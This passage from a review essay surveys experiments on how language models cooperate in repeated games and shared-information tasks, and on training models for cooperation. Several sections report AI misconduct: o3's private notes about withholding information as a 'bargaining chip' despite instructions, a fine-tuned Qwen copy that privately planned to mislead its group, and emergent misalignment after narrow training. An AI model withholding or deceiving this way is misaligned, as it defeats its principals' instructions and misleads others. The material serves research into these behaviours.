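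The 48-fold figure is also hard to interpret because the two models faced different opponents. Opus 4.6 played 72 cooperation trials, all against simple fixed programs such as tit for tat. GPT-5 Nano played 378, many of them against other language models. Opus 4.6's opponents had cooperated in the previous round 72 per cent of the time, and GPT-5 Nano's only 31 per cent. This matters because Opus 4.6 cooperated 93 per cent of the time after an opponent cooperated and less than 5 per cent of the time after one defected. If its opponents had cooperated as rarely as GPT-5 Nano's did, it would have cooperated in only about 38 per cent of rounds, which would still leave a large gap between the two models, but one smaller than 48-fold. This adjustment goes too far, since GPT-5 Nano's opponents were often responding to GPT-5 Nano's own defections.

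Affonso also reports that a model's developer explains more of the variance in cooperation than its size, reasoning ability or generation. The supporting table gives only averages and ranges for each developer, which are not enough to show this. Differences between the seven developers account for about 40 per cent of the variance, by a rough calculation from the 25 cooperation rates. But splitting the models into the nine that faced only fixed programs and the sixteen that also faced other models accounts for 36 per cent. The nine were also the developers' stronger models, so we cannot tell from these data how much of the variance is due to the developer, the model's strength or its opponents.

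Comparisons among the sixteen are fairer. OpenAI's cooperation rates fell with each newer model, from 50.3 per cent for GPT-4o Mini to 38.5 for GPT-4.1 Mini and 6.3 for GPT-5 Mini. Google's rose, from 8.3 per cent for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 28.5 for 2.5 Flash and 56.8 for 3 Flash. Affonso warns that a firm upgrading from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini would get a model that defects 33 times as often. That figure is wrong, because defections rose from about 50 to 94 per cent of rounds, which is not quite double. A firm that relied on the older model to build relationships with suppliers would still notice the change.

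### The last round

A selfish player can have good reason to cooperate in these games. Suppose a model plays ten rounds against tit for tat with the loading-bay payoffs. Always defecting earns it 5 points in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine, a total of 14, while always cooperating earns it 30. Cooperating for nine rounds and defecting in the tenth earns it 9 × 3 + 5 = 32, because its opponent cannot respond after the last round. So a skilled player that wanted only points, and expected its opponent to reciprocate, would cooperate in 90 per cent of rounds.

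Google's Gemini 3 Pro played somewhat like this, cooperating in 54 per cent of ninth rounds and in none of the tenth. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 went from cooperating in 47 per cent of ninth rounds to 1.5 per cent of tenth rounds. GPT-5 Nano hardly ever cooperated in any round. Since that strategy earns few points against opponents that reciprocate, its low score may reflect a lack of strategic skill as much as a lack of goodwill.

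Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 57 per cent of last rounds, about the same as in the ninth round. People playing games of a known length typically cooperate in 10 to 20 per cent of last rounds. Affonso suggests that some of the Claude models treat cooperation as valuable in itself, because they cooperated and still wrote about fairness in the last round, when they could gain nothing further by cooperating. But Affonso acknowledges that they may just not tend to reason backwards from the end of the game. The estimates are also imprecise because the stronger models played each opponent only once in each game.

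It is also unclear whether a model that cooperates in these games will be generous when it bargains. Affonso concludes that cooperation and generosity are unrelated, because models demanded similar shares however often they cooperated. But the paper also reports that OpenAI's newest models, some of which cooperated least, offered less and demanded more than Anthropic's.

### When helping costs nothing

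In a prisoner's dilemma, an agent gives something up by cooperating. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) tests whether language models cooperate when they lose nothing by it. Ten copies of the same model work for an imaginary company for 20 rounds. The agents start with different pieces of information, 100 in all. Each agent always has two tasks, and each task requires four particular pieces. The agents can ask one another for information, send it and submit finished tasks. A public directory shows who has each piece, and agents keep any information they send.

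An agent earns revenue only from the tasks it submits, so it neither gains nor loses by helping others. But it is instructed to cooperate with the other agents to maximise the whole system's revenue.

A simple program that always asks, shares and submits completes 204 tasks. Yadav and colleagues ran each of eight language models five times. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 79 per cent of the program's total, while OpenAI's o3 averaged 17 per cent, less than the 50 per cent of the weaker o3-mini. Across the eight models, performance barely correlated with a general capability rating (*r* = 0.16), but with so few models the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. The experiment therefore shows that a capable model can cooperate badly even when it loses nothing by helping, but not whether capable models usually do.

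A team might do badly because its members won't share or because they can't manage the work. Yadav and colleagues automated one half of the exchange at a time to distinguish these causes. In one version, software requested every missing piece for the agents, so a model that still did badly was presumably failing to send information. In the other, software truthfully answered every request, so a low score suggested that the model was bad at asking for information or submitting tasks. The table gives each model's output as a percentage of the simple program's.

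| Model | Nothing automated | Requests automated | Answers automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9 | 99.1 | 89.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7 | 90.7 | 80.3 |
| o3-mini | 50.4 | 17.2 | 92.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8 | 70.5 | 75.5 |
| GPT-5-mini | 38.6 | 18.6 | 95.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5 | 86.4 | 25.6 |
| o3 | 16.9 | 15.2 | 94.9 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8 | 30.1 | 14.4 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash seems willing to help but bad at the work, while o3 seems capable but unwilling. The agents wrote private notes each round, and 39 per cent of o3's contained language about withholding information or using it as leverage. In one, o3 described a piece of information as "a great bargaining chip". Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 used no such language in theirs.

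Yadav and colleagues conclude that o3, o3-mini and GPT-5-mini were unwilling to cooperate. The evidence that o3-mini was unwilling is weak. It completed far fewer tasks when software made its requests for it than when it had to make them itself, which unwillingness alone would not explain. When software made the requests, it also failed to submit about 40 per cent of the tasks it could have submitted, although even a selfish agent would want the revenue. Only 0.1 per cent of its notes mentioned withholding or leverage. Perhaps it could not cope with so many requests. Even o3 may have misunderstood the game. In one note it planned to delay sending information "so I can retain what I need", although it would have kept a copy anyway.

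Next, Yadav and colleagues returned to the original set-up and tried three changes, one at a time. The first was an explicit protocol telling agents to request everything they needed, send whatever others requested and submit tasks as soon as they could. The second was a bonus for each piece of information an agent sent, worth a tenth of the revenue from a task. The third hid the other agents' revenues and some of the record of earlier rounds.

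The protocol raised o3's output by 83 per cent and the bonus raised it by 191 per cent, which suggests that incentives were a large part of its problem. But even with the bonus, it completed only 100 of a possible 204 tasks. A competent selfish agent would have shared everything once sharing was rewarded, so selfishness can't explain the remaining shortfall. GPT-5-mini gained more from the protocol (99 per cent) than from the bonus (75 per cent), even though the earlier test had classed it as unwilling. Neither change made much difference to Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4. Hiding information more than doubled GPT-4.1-mini's very low output but reduced Claude Sonnet 4's by 15 per cent.

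An agent that deliberately withheld information in this experiment also failed its principal, who had given clear instructions. If o3 believed that bargaining would raise the group's revenue, it was intent-aligned but mistaken, like the assistant that bought apples. If it was pursuing its own revenue, it was misaligned. The results do not show which explanation is correct.

### Longer memories

*The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that giving language model agents a longer memory of earlier events often made cooperation worse, even though reciprocity requires some memory of what others did.

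They tested seven models in four games, with two or three copies of the same model playing one another. Agents could see between 0 and 80 past rounds, and each setting had three runs of up to 500 rounds. They told the agents that the game was very likely to continue after each round (with a 99 per cent chance, for example) and instructed them to aim for long-term reward. This gave even selfish players good reason to cooperate.

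Liu and colleagues found that letting language models see more past rounds reduced cooperation in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, writing out its reasoning before each move, cooperated in 99.1 per cent of prisoner's dilemma rounds when it could see one past round, 36.2 per cent when it could see five and 20.6 per cent when it could see eighty. Meta's Llama-3.3-70B cooperated 100 per cent of the time with either one round or eighty.

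More capable models also sometimes cooperated less when they could see more past rounds. GPT-OSS-120B, a larger version of GPT-OSS-20B, always cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma when it could see at least one past round. But in the public goods game its cooperation fell to 4 per cent when it could see eighty rounds, while the much smaller Mistral-7B still cooperated 50 per cent of the time. In the trust game, where cooperation depends on one player trusting another to return a favour, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated 100 per cent of the time when it could see one past round, 33 per cent with ten and 7 per cent with eighty.

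One reason may be that a longer record is more likely to contain a defection. Suppose an agent's partner defects by mistake in 2 per cent of rounds. If the agent can see only the last round, it sees a defection 2 per cent of the time. If it can see the last eighty, it sees at least one about 80 per cent of the time. It may then retaliate for a defection that happened long ago, which gives its partner a reason to retaliate too.

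Liu and colleagues tested whether the problem was the length of the record or its contents. They gave agents in the trust game an 80-round record in which 78 rounds were invented and showed only mutual cooperation. Cooperation rose substantially in all five models tested this way, so the contents were the main cause. This also makes Llama's perfect score in the prisoner's dilemma less impressive. Its copies cooperated with each other throughout, so a longer memory only added more rounds of cooperation. We can't tell from that score how they would have treated a partner that cheated.

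Liu and colleagues also asked models to choose without writing out their reasoning, and longer memory then generally reduced cooperation less than when they did write it out. In the most extreme case, Llama-3.3-70B with eighty remembered rounds cooperated 7 per cent of the time when it wrote out its reasoning and 100 per cent when it did not. Liu and colleagues relate this to earlier findings that reasoning models can cooperate less than other models, reported in Li and Shirado's *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) and in *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025).

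Affonso's results do not show the same pattern. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39.8 per cent of the time without extended reasoning and 39.3 per cent with it, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate fell only from 28.5 to 26.5 per cent. Those games mostly lasted ten rounds, so the models had much less history to consider. Reasoning may reduce cooperation only slightly in short games but much more in long ones, where a model can list dozens of past defections before it chooses.

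### When the moral choice pays less

Neither Affonso nor Liu and colleagues gave their models a moral reason to cooperate. Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025) added moral reasons in *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge*. In one of their scenarios, the model runs a company that competes with a single rival for 100 new users a month. It can develop its product with data that respects people's privacy or data that violates it. If both companies respect privacy, they get 50 users each. If only one does, it gets 25 and the other gets 75. If both violate privacy, watchdogs notice and each gets 30. This is a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating also protects the users.

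In another scenario, the model can honour a contract to share its earnings with a business partner or lie about how much it earned. In a third, it can make a cleaning product safely or save money by harming the environment. A neutral version has no moral content. Backmann and colleagues tested nine models on these scenarios as prisoner's dilemmas and as public goods games, running each set-up five times. The opponent was a program that either always cooperated or always defected. In some runs, the game ended early if the model earned too little.

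All nine models cooperated more when the story had moral content. GPT-4o's cooperation rose the most, from 20.1 to 68.1 per cent. But no model consistently did what the story presented as right. Average scores in the moral scenarios ranged from 7.9 per cent for Qwen-3-235B to 76.3 per cent for GPT-4o-mini. The models also cooperated less when low earnings could end the game.

A model that scores high here is easy to exploit. A model playing tit for tat would cooperate every time with the opponent that always cooperated and almost never with the one that never did, for an average of about 50 per cent. To average 76.3 per cent, GPT-4o-mini must have cooperated at least about half the time with opponents that never cooperated. Its average payoff was only 24 per cent of the way from the worst it could have earned to the best. A company would have good reason not to let such a model negotiate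 for it.

But tit for tat is not always the right standard. It may be fair to stop honouring a contract that a business partner has broken, but a rival's privacy violations don't excuse violating the privacy of one's own users, who have done nothing wrong. Yet most models behaved best in the contract scenario, where the partner stood to lose, and worst in the privacy scenario. Backmann and colleagues suggest that the models were more considerate towards a partner than towards a competitor. If so, outsiders may be at risk whenever helping them also means being lenient with a rival.

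### Why the results disagree

Several models appear in more than one study, and their scores vary widely. The first three columns of the table show how often each model cooperated, or how much it contributed. The last column shows how close it came to the simple program's output when software made the requests.

| Model | Affonso, ten games | Backmann and colleagues, neutral | Backmann and colleagues, moral | Yadav and colleagues, requests automated |
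|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 36.6 | 0.7 | 15.3 | 70.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28.5 | 17.8 | 30.1 | 86.4 |
| o3-mini | – | 20.1 | 46.9 | 17.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 50.3 | 32.8 | 76.3 | – |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 19.9 | 19.9 | 48.7 | – |

DeepSeek-R1 almost never cooperated in the neutral games but was fairly helpful when helping was free. o3-mini showed the opposite pattern, although its low score in the last column may not reflect unwillingness. A single trait called "cooperativeness" seems unlikely to explain both results.

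Llama-3.3-70B is the most striking case. It cooperated 100 per cent of the time in Liu and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, but only about 20 per cent of the time in Affonso's study and in Backmann and colleagues' study. In Liu and colleagues' study, it played a copy of itself in a game that was expected to last a long time. In Affonso's, it faced many kinds of opponent in a game with a known end. In Backmann and colleagues', its opponents never responded to what it did, and half of them always defected. These results are compatible, but none of them shows how cooperative Llama is in general.

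Changing the story around a game can affect a model's cooperation much more than paraphrasing the prompt. When Backmann and colleagues paraphrased some of their prompts, GPT-4o's and DeepSeek-R1's cooperation changed by less than 2 percentage points on average. But turning a neutral game into a story about contracts, privacy or pollution changed GPT-4o's cooperation by 48 points. A developer who tests a model only on abstract games could therefore badly misjudge what it will do in an office, even if rewording the games makes no difference.

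The evidence does not support a general trend, in either direction, between a model's capability and how much it cooperates. In Affonso's study, the nine stronger models averaged 55 per cent cooperation and the other sixteen averaged 30, but the stronger models had more cooperative opponents. OpenAI's small models cooperated less with each generation. Yadav and colleagues found no clear relationship, and in Backmann and colleagues' study the small GPT-4o-mini had the highest score. There may be no general trend, since a more capable model should be better at recognising both that cooperation scores higher against tit for tat and that defection scores higher in the last round.

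### What a cooperation rate leaves out

These games are also poor evidence about a model's values. The prisoner's dilemma appears in many textbooks, often with the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, and language models were almost certainly trained on many discussions of it. Those payoffs identify the game even when the options are called J and F. A model might cooperate because it is repeating advice about tit for tat, or defect because that is the standard answer to an exam question. It might act differently in a dispute over a late delivery that is a prisoner's dilemma but isn't described as one.

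It is also unclear how a model interprets the points. Affonso's prompts don't specify whom the model is acting for, so it has to infer what the person who set up the game wants. If it infers that it should maximize its points, defecting in the last round is an attempt to be helpful. A model that gives up points out of kindness might be misreading its task. A model negotiating for a charity should perhaps play the same game differently from one negotiating for a bank, and neither choice would show what the model itself values.

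Even if we knew that a model wanted points, its cooperation could come from self-interest, a habit of reciprocating, concern for the other player or failure to notice that it could gain by defecting. Researchers can rule out some of these explanations. If the model cooperates in a round it knows is the last, self-interest is hard to credit as the reason. Researchers can also have its partner defect once to see whether the model forgives. And they could ask the model, before it plays, which move would earn it the most points. If it correctly answers "defect" and cooperates anyway, it has not overlooked the chance to gain.

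A model could pass all these tests and still not care about people, because the other player is usually another program and nobody outside the game is affected. If Fish and colleagues' pricing experiment had counted only the two sellers' profits, keeping prices high would have looked like excellent cooperation. To learn whether a model values people's interests, researchers need to include people whom the players could profit from harming together, and see whether the model refuses to harm them.

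## Whether training for cooperation carries over to values

Those experiments tested models as their developers had released them. Other researchers have trained or instructed models to cooperate, and some describe this as moral alignment. A program can score millions of games without asking anyone what they value, so games would be an easy way to teach values if practice at sharing made a model honest and considerate in general.

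Whether training for cooperation carries over to values depends on how widely it changes a model's behaviour. Suppose we train an AI dispatcher to share a loading bay with one particular rival. It might then share with rivals it has never met (transfer to new partners). It might also behave well when the payoffs are different, as in a dispute over who pays to repair the bay (transfer to new games). Or it might start telling customers the truth about late parcels and keeping its vans off the neighbours' drives, although customers and neighbours had no part in its training (transfer to conduct outside games). Strategic skill alone could explain the first two kinds of transfer, so the third would be much stronger evidence that the model's values had changed.

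### Four ways to make a model more cooperative

Most of this work uses reinforcement learning, in which a program scores what a model does and adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The simplest way to encourage cooperation is to reward each player for the group's total payoff:

reward = own payoff + other player's payoff

A dispatcher with this reward counts its rival's profit as much as its own, so it always cooperates, even with a rival that always defects.

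Another way is to keep the player's own payoff but subtract a penalty, ξ, for breaking a moral rule. The rule might be not to defect against someone who cooperated last time:

reward = own payoff − ξ if the player breaks the rule, and own payoff otherwise

Suppose ξ is 3. After the rival cooperates, defecting yields 5 − 3 = 2 if the rival cooperates again and 1 − 3 = −2 if it doesn't. Cooperating yields more in both cases, 3 and 0 respectively. After the rival defects, there is no penalty, so defecting yields more, as usual. So even a dispatcher that looks only one round ahead does best by playing tit for tat.

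A moral reward can also ask what would happen if everyone acted the same way. Lu, Chen and Hansen (2025), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, use an idea from economics called *homo moralis*, whose simplest form is:

value = (1 − κ) × own payoff + κ × own payoff if the other player did the same

The moral weight κ is at least 0 and less than 1. At the loading bay, when the other side cooperates, defecting is worth 5 − 4κ and cooperating is worth 3, so cooperating is at least as good once κ reaches ½. Lu and colleagues worked out what a selfish player and a moral player would choose in a prisoner's dilemma where one side moves first, then trained GPT-4o to imitate those choices instead of using reinforcement learning.

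Opponent shaping leaves the payoffs alone and changes how a player learns from them. The player takes into account that its partner is learning too, and that its own moves affect what the partner learns. One such method, Advantage Alignment, gives each move a credit:

credit = own advantage + βγ × partner's advantage × own recent advantages

An "advantage" is how much better a player did than usual, and β and γ are constants.

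Finally, a prompt can tell a model what to prefer, with no training at all. Psychologists measure how much people care about others' payoffs by asking them to divide points between themselves and a stranger, and they express the answer as an angle called *social value orientation*:

angle = arctan[(average given to the other − 50) / (average kept − 50)]

Someone who keeps 85 points on average and gives the other person 70 has an angle of about 30 degrees, which counts as cooperative. Individualists have angles between about −12 and 22 degrees. A researcher can put such an angle in the prompt and tell the model to act on it.

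Only the group reward and the moral rewards change what counts as success. With opponent shaping, the player's goal is still its own payoff, and it learns a better way to get it. A prompt doesn't change the model, and whoever writes the next prompt can ask for the opposite.

### Moral rewards in the prisoner's dilemma

Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, trained Gemma2-2b-it, a small language model from Google, on a repeated prisoner's dilemma. They called the options "action1" and "action2" and didn't name the game, to make the model less likely to repeat material about it from its earlier training data. Some copies got their own payoff as a reward. Others got a "utilitarian" reward, the sum of both players' payoffs, or a "deontological" one, which was −3 for defecting against a player who had just cooperated and 0 otherwise. A fourth group got their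 own payoff, minus 3 whenever they defected in that way. Each version was trained five times, for 1,000 episodes each time.

Against tit for tat, the copies with the selfish reward learned to defect, probably because the training rewarded each move only for its immediate payoff. Defecting is a poor strategy against tit for tat in the long run. The deontological copies almost never broke their rule and came to prefer cooperation generally, although they would have lost nothing by defecting against a defector. The utilitarian copies cooperated with tit for tat throughout. Tennant and colleagues also trained some copies with the selfish reward for 500 episodes and then switched them to a moral reward. These copies partly unlearned their selfishness during training, and in later tests they played much like the copies trained only with moral rewards.

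This is an odd way to align a model. The prompt asked for the action that would score the most points, and a utilitarian copy that cooperated with a persistent defector ignored that request because training had rewarded it for doing so. A user who wanted points would not approve, even if the developer did.

To test transfer, Tennant and colleagues had the trained copies play four other two-player games against an opponent that moved at random, with the options renamed "action3" and "action4". They measured "moral regret", the gap between the highest moral reward a copy could have earned and the reward it earned. The deontological copies had very little regret by their own standard in any of the games. They mostly defected after the opponent defected and almost never defected after it cooperated.

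The utilitarian copies did worse. They nearly always cooperated, even in a game where the players had to defect to reach the highest total. They seem to have learned to cooperate rather than to maximise the total. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating also maximises the total, so the training didn't distinguish between the two. Always cooperating also never breaks the deontological rule, so the utilitarian copies scored as well on that rule as the copies trained to follow it.

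Even the deontological result is weaker than it looks, because the cooperative option still had the lower number in the new games. A model could have followed the rule perfectly, without considering anyone's payoffs, by learning to choose the lower number whenever its opponent had just done so. When Tennant and colleagues swapped the meanings of the two original labels, the copies' behaviour changed, which suggests that they relied at least partly on the labels.

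Tennant and colleagues also tested the copies outside games, using three unrelated prompts that called for an action but had no payoff table, with "action1" and "action2" as the possible answers. The copies tended to choose as they had in the prisoner's dilemma, especially if a prompt mentioned a game or another agent's previous action. The researchers regard these choices as consistent with the values the copies had learned. But a preference for "action1" is hard to see as a value when nothing is at stake for anyone, and it could just as well be a habit left over from training.

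### New dilemmas in place of new games

An and Du (2026) argue in *MoralReason* that Tennant and colleagues' training and test games were too similar, and the training too long, to prove that the model had generalised. They also criticise both Tennant's work and Lu's for examining only the models' choices and not their reasoning.

An and Du used written dilemmas instead. In one, an enemy soldier is wounded and helpless but will soon be able to fight again, and the model must say whether it would kill him. An and Du had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 work out what a utilitarian, a deontologist and a virtue ethicist would each do in 680 dilemmas on which human annotators had disagreed. The three answers differed on 171 of them. An and Du used 119 of these for training and 50 for testing.

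They trained a separate copy of Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, on each theory. A copy gained 3 points for making the choice its theory recommended, lost 1 for making the other choice and lost 3 for an unclear answer. It also gained 0.3 points for each word in its reasoning typical of the theory, up to 2 points. On the test dilemmas, the alignment score rose from 0.207 to 0.964 for the utilitarian copy and from 0.207 to 0.657 for the deontological copy. The model already leaned towards virtue ethics, with a score of 0.586, and further training in that direction did not help.

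These figures somewhat overstate how well the method works, because they are the best scores at any point in training, measured on the same 50 dilemmas that serve as the test. The deontological copy got worse after peaking halfway through training. A score of 0.964 also doesn't mean that 96 per cent of the answers were utilitarian, because the scoring formula magnifies differences between the theories. And if most of these disagreements set a good outcome against a familiar rule, as the soldier example does, a copy could look utilitarian simply by always choosing to break the rule.

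Still, the dilemmas vary far more than a handful of payoff tables do, so this is better evidence that a moral lesson can carry over to new cases. But it isn't evidence about cooperation, because nobody in the dilemmas is bargaining with the model. It also covers only what a model says it would do, and a model that gives the approved answer about a wounded soldier might still lie to a customer to make a sale.

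### Training alongside a partner who is also learning

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, first studied what happens when each player learns only to increase its own payoff. They used three games, including a repeated prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as the loading bay and a game in which the players divided hats, books and balls that they valued differently.

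In the last game, Trust-and-Split, two players talk before dividing ten coins. Each privately receives rock, paper or scissors. The player with the winning hand values each coin at 10, and the other values each at 1. They exchange one message each, then both say how many coins they want. If their requests total more than ten, they split the coins in proportion to those requests. If both ask for all ten, they get five each, worth 50 to one and 5 to the other, an average of 27.5. If they are honest and leave all the coins to whoever values them more, the average is 50. They see each other's hands after every round, so each can tell whether the other lied.

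Models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families learned to play greedily in all three games. In Trust-and-Split, their messages reported their hands accurately, but they still proposed taking all the coins.

Advantage Alignment changes one part of the training. The whole procedure runs as follows.

1. Two copies of the model play many ten-round games, in groups that share the same random events, such as the hands each player gets.
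2. For each round, the program adds up what each player earned from then on, counting later rounds for less. It subtracts the average from the other games in the group, and the result is the player's advantage.
3. It multiplies the partner's advantage by the sum of the player's own earlier advantages, with recent ones counting for more. It scales the result by βγ and adds it to the player's own advantage.
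4. It makes the player's move more likely if this total is positive and less likely if it is negative.
5. It repeats the process, with the current model facing an older version of itself about half the time.

Ordinary multi-agent reinforcement learning skips step 3. The effect of that step can be calculated with the constants Piche and colleagues used for the prisoner's dilemma, β = 0.5 and γ = 0.9. If cooperating now would give a player an advantage of −0.5 and its partner an advantage of 1, ordinary learning discourages the move because −0.5 is negative. If the player's earlier advantages add up to 2, Advantage Alignment gives the move a credit of −0.5 + 0.45 × 1 × 2 = 0.4 and encourages it. If they add up to −2, the credit is −1.4, so the method discourages cooperation more strongly than ordinary learning does. A player therefore learns to help its partner after doing well and to hurt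 its partner after doing badly.

The table gives average payoffs per round in Trust-and-Split over eight runs, all with Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. The greedy player is a model trained on its own payoff.

| Training | Payoff with a copy of itself | Payoff with a greedy player | Greedy player's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own payoff | 27.5 | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Group's total payoff | 49.9 | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 26.2 | 30.0 |

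The group reward works almost perfectly when every player has it but fails badly against a greedy player. Advantage Alignment protects against greedy players but loses some of the gains from cooperation. In two of the eight runs, however, the players turned greedy. If those two averaged 27.5, the other six averaged about 46, close to the maximum. The method may also depend on the model. When Piche and colleagues tried it on Olmo3 7B with the same settings, all three runs broke down and the model produced malformed output.

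Piche and colleagues also tested the trained players by training new opponents to beat them. An opponent trained against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger OpenAI model run at a low reasoning setting, learned to exploit it, sometimes by claiming that scissors beat rock, which the model accepted. When trained against the Advantage Alignment player, an opponent found no way to exploit it and learned to cooperate.

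This is good evidence of transfer to new partners. But these players don't always treat cooperators well. They did in the prisoner's dilemma, but when dividing hats, books and balls with a partner that always cooperated, they took 134 and left it 102.7. That makes sense if they cooperate to influence partners who might retaliate, because this partner never would. They may be honest for the same reason, since every lie in Trust-and-Split is revealed a moment later. Piche and colleagues trained separate players for each game, so their results don't show whether what a player learns in one game helps in another.

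### Telling a model how much to care

In *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment*, Saponara, Abels and colleagues (2026) used prompts with a different aim, to make language models imitate the variety of human behaviour, including selfishness. By "behavioural alignment" they mean resembling people.

The test was the centipede game. A pot starts at 40 points and grows by 40 each turn. The player whose turn it is can pass, or end the game by taking three quarters of the pot and leaving the other player a quarter. After six passes the game ends, and the players get nothing in one version and half the pot each in the other. Both gain if the game goes on for a while, but each wants to take the larger share just before the other does. Two selfish players who reason backwards from the end would stop on the first turn, when the pot is smallest.

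Saponara and colleagues gave eight models the social value orientations of real participants. In the prompt, they listed how a participant had divided points in six earlier choices, told the model that these choices reflected its own preferences, and instructed it to act accordingly. (In another set of prompts, the model predicted what such a participant would do.) More prosocial profiles generally made the models less likely to take the pot. On average, the profiles reduced the models' error in matching human behaviour by 36 per cent in the version with a fair ending and 25 per cent in the zero-ending version. But even with the profiles, six of the eight models were further from human behaviour in the zero-ending version than a program that tossed a coin at every turn.

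The profiles worked, but the models did not seem to have stable orientations of their own. When Saponara and colleagues gave them the same point-dividing task with no profile, GPT-5.4's answers were self-interested when it was asked for its own preference and prosocial when it was asked to predict a participant's. Reversing the order of the options also changed the answers, and the models' orientations did not predict how they played the centipede game. Saponara and colleagues conclude that the models can work out what a prosocial person would do without being prosocial themselves.

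So the models can predict how someone with given preferences would act in a new game, and an instruction can get them to act that way. This is useful, but the models may stop following the instruction when it lowers their payoff. Backmann and colleagues gave models a moral reason to cooperate, and the models often did not cooperate when doing so would have lowered their payoff.

### Does any of this reach beyond games?

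No published study appears to have trained a model to cooperate in games and then measured its honesty or its concern for outsiders. Some closely related recent work gives reasons both to expect an effect and to doubt it.

In the most relevant experiment, *Social Priors* (Kumar, Eilender and Anderson, 2026) trained copies of Qwen3-32B on invented articles, reports and forum posts about how people use AI assistants. The documents covered the same kinds of task, but some copies were trained on a set in which most users wanted to help others, and some on a set in which most users wanted to exploit them. None of the documents was about playing games. Yet when the copies later played a trust game, in which any money they sent would triple and the other player could return some of it, those trained on documents about exploitative users sent less to people than those trained on documents about kind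 ones.

Besides sending less money, the copies that had read about exploitative users saw bad intentions in 78 per cent of harmless requests, compared with at most 2 per cent for the other copies. They also scored higher for manipulative and callous traits and were rated lower for alignment. Kumar and colleagues placed one of them in a simulated group of five sharing a limited resource. The group used up the resource in all 15 trials, and each time that copy had privately planned in the first month to mislead the others.

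A model's trust in people can therefore shift together with its behavior in games and elsewhere. But the training changed the copies' beliefs about people, and their behavior in games and elsewhere shifted as a result. This doesn't show that changing how a model plays would change its trust in people or its behavior outside games. The clearest effects outside games were also harmful.

Harmful training may carry over to other behavior more easily than beneficial training does. In *emergent misalignment*, training a model on something narrow and bad makes it bad in general. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes how GPT-4o became broadly misaligned after training on wrong advice in areas such as car maintenance. Correct advice in the same areas did not have this effect. By analogy, training a model to defect might worsen its conduct elsewhere even if training it to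 cooperate didn't improve that conduct.

On the other hand, the damage may not reach very far. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that it was worst on prompts that resembled the training data, as judged by how the original model represented them internally. The rank correlation between distance from the training data and bad behaviour averaged −0.73. A payoff table looks very different from a customer's question about a late parcel, so if good conduct spreads in the same way, training on abstract games would mostly improve behaviour in games.

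Other evidence addresses the reverse question of whether making a model more helpful also makes it more cooperative. *Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared seven families of models before and after post-training. Copies of each model played one another for 200 rounds in seven social dilemmas. When they could see the previous forty rounds, the post-trained models on average cooperated less than the originals in all six games with a cooperative option. In one of these, a player could give up some of its own payoff so that two others gained 2.4 times as much in total. The original models did so 54 per cent of the time, compared with 16 per cent after training on example answers and 12 per cent after further training on preferences or rewards.

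The comparison shows that ordinary post-training doesn't produce reliable cooperation as a by-product. It doesn't show that post-training destroys a cooperative nature, because the original models may not have understood the game. They cooperated 53 or 54 per cent of the time even when the benefits were barely worth the cost, which is about the rate that random choices would produce.

### How to test it

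A proper test would start with several models, since Affonso found that models differ greatly in how much they cooperate before any special training. Researchers would then train copies of each model in four ways: on the copy's own payoff, on the group's total payoff, on a payoff with a moral penalty, and with Advantage Alignment. A control group would get the same amount of training on games with no conflict of interest, to show how much of any change comes from extra training alone. Each method would need many runs, because a few runs that produced greedy models could otherwise determine the result.

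The researchers should vary the stories in the training games and change the name and position of the cooperative option, so that a copy can't succeed by always picking "action1". Before going further, they should check that the copies play differently with new partners and in new games, because otherwise there is nothing to carry over.

The main tests would then involve no points. To test honesty, the researchers might have a copy work for a shop whose owner wants more sales, and have a customer ask it whether a fridge has a known fault. To test care for third parties, they might have it negotiate a waste contract between two firms that could both save money by polluting a village's well. People would need to judge the answers without knowing how each copy had been trained. To detect a fall in the rate of lying from 20 to 15 per cent with reasonable confidence, the researchers would need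 about 900 cases per group, and more if separate runs of the same method gave different results.

The waste contract matters most because it separates being cooperative from caring about people. If the copies trained on the group's total agree to pollute the well more often than the control group does, the training would have taught them to please whoever they are negotiating with and made them more dangerous to everyone else. If they refuse more often and are also more honest about the fridge, that would be the first real sign that cooperation training had changed their values. The researchers could then repeat the tests with prompts that look less and less like the training games, to find out where the effect stops.

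## What trust and shared understanding require of an AI system

An AI system can have good intentions and still misunderstand people or give them no grounds to trust it. If cooperation training made an AI dispatcher care about everyone its decisions affect, it could still fail those people by misreading what they knew or wanted. They might also refuse to rely on it because they had no way to tell that it cared.

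### Working out what others know and want

Psychologists call the ability to attribute beliefs, goals and intentions to others *theory of mind*. Dafoe and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car approaching a pedestrian who is walking fast and looking at her phone. The car has to judge whether she wants to cross (her preferences) and whether she has noticed it (her beliefs). If it stops for her, she also needs to know that it has seen her, or she will stay on the kerb and both of them will wait.

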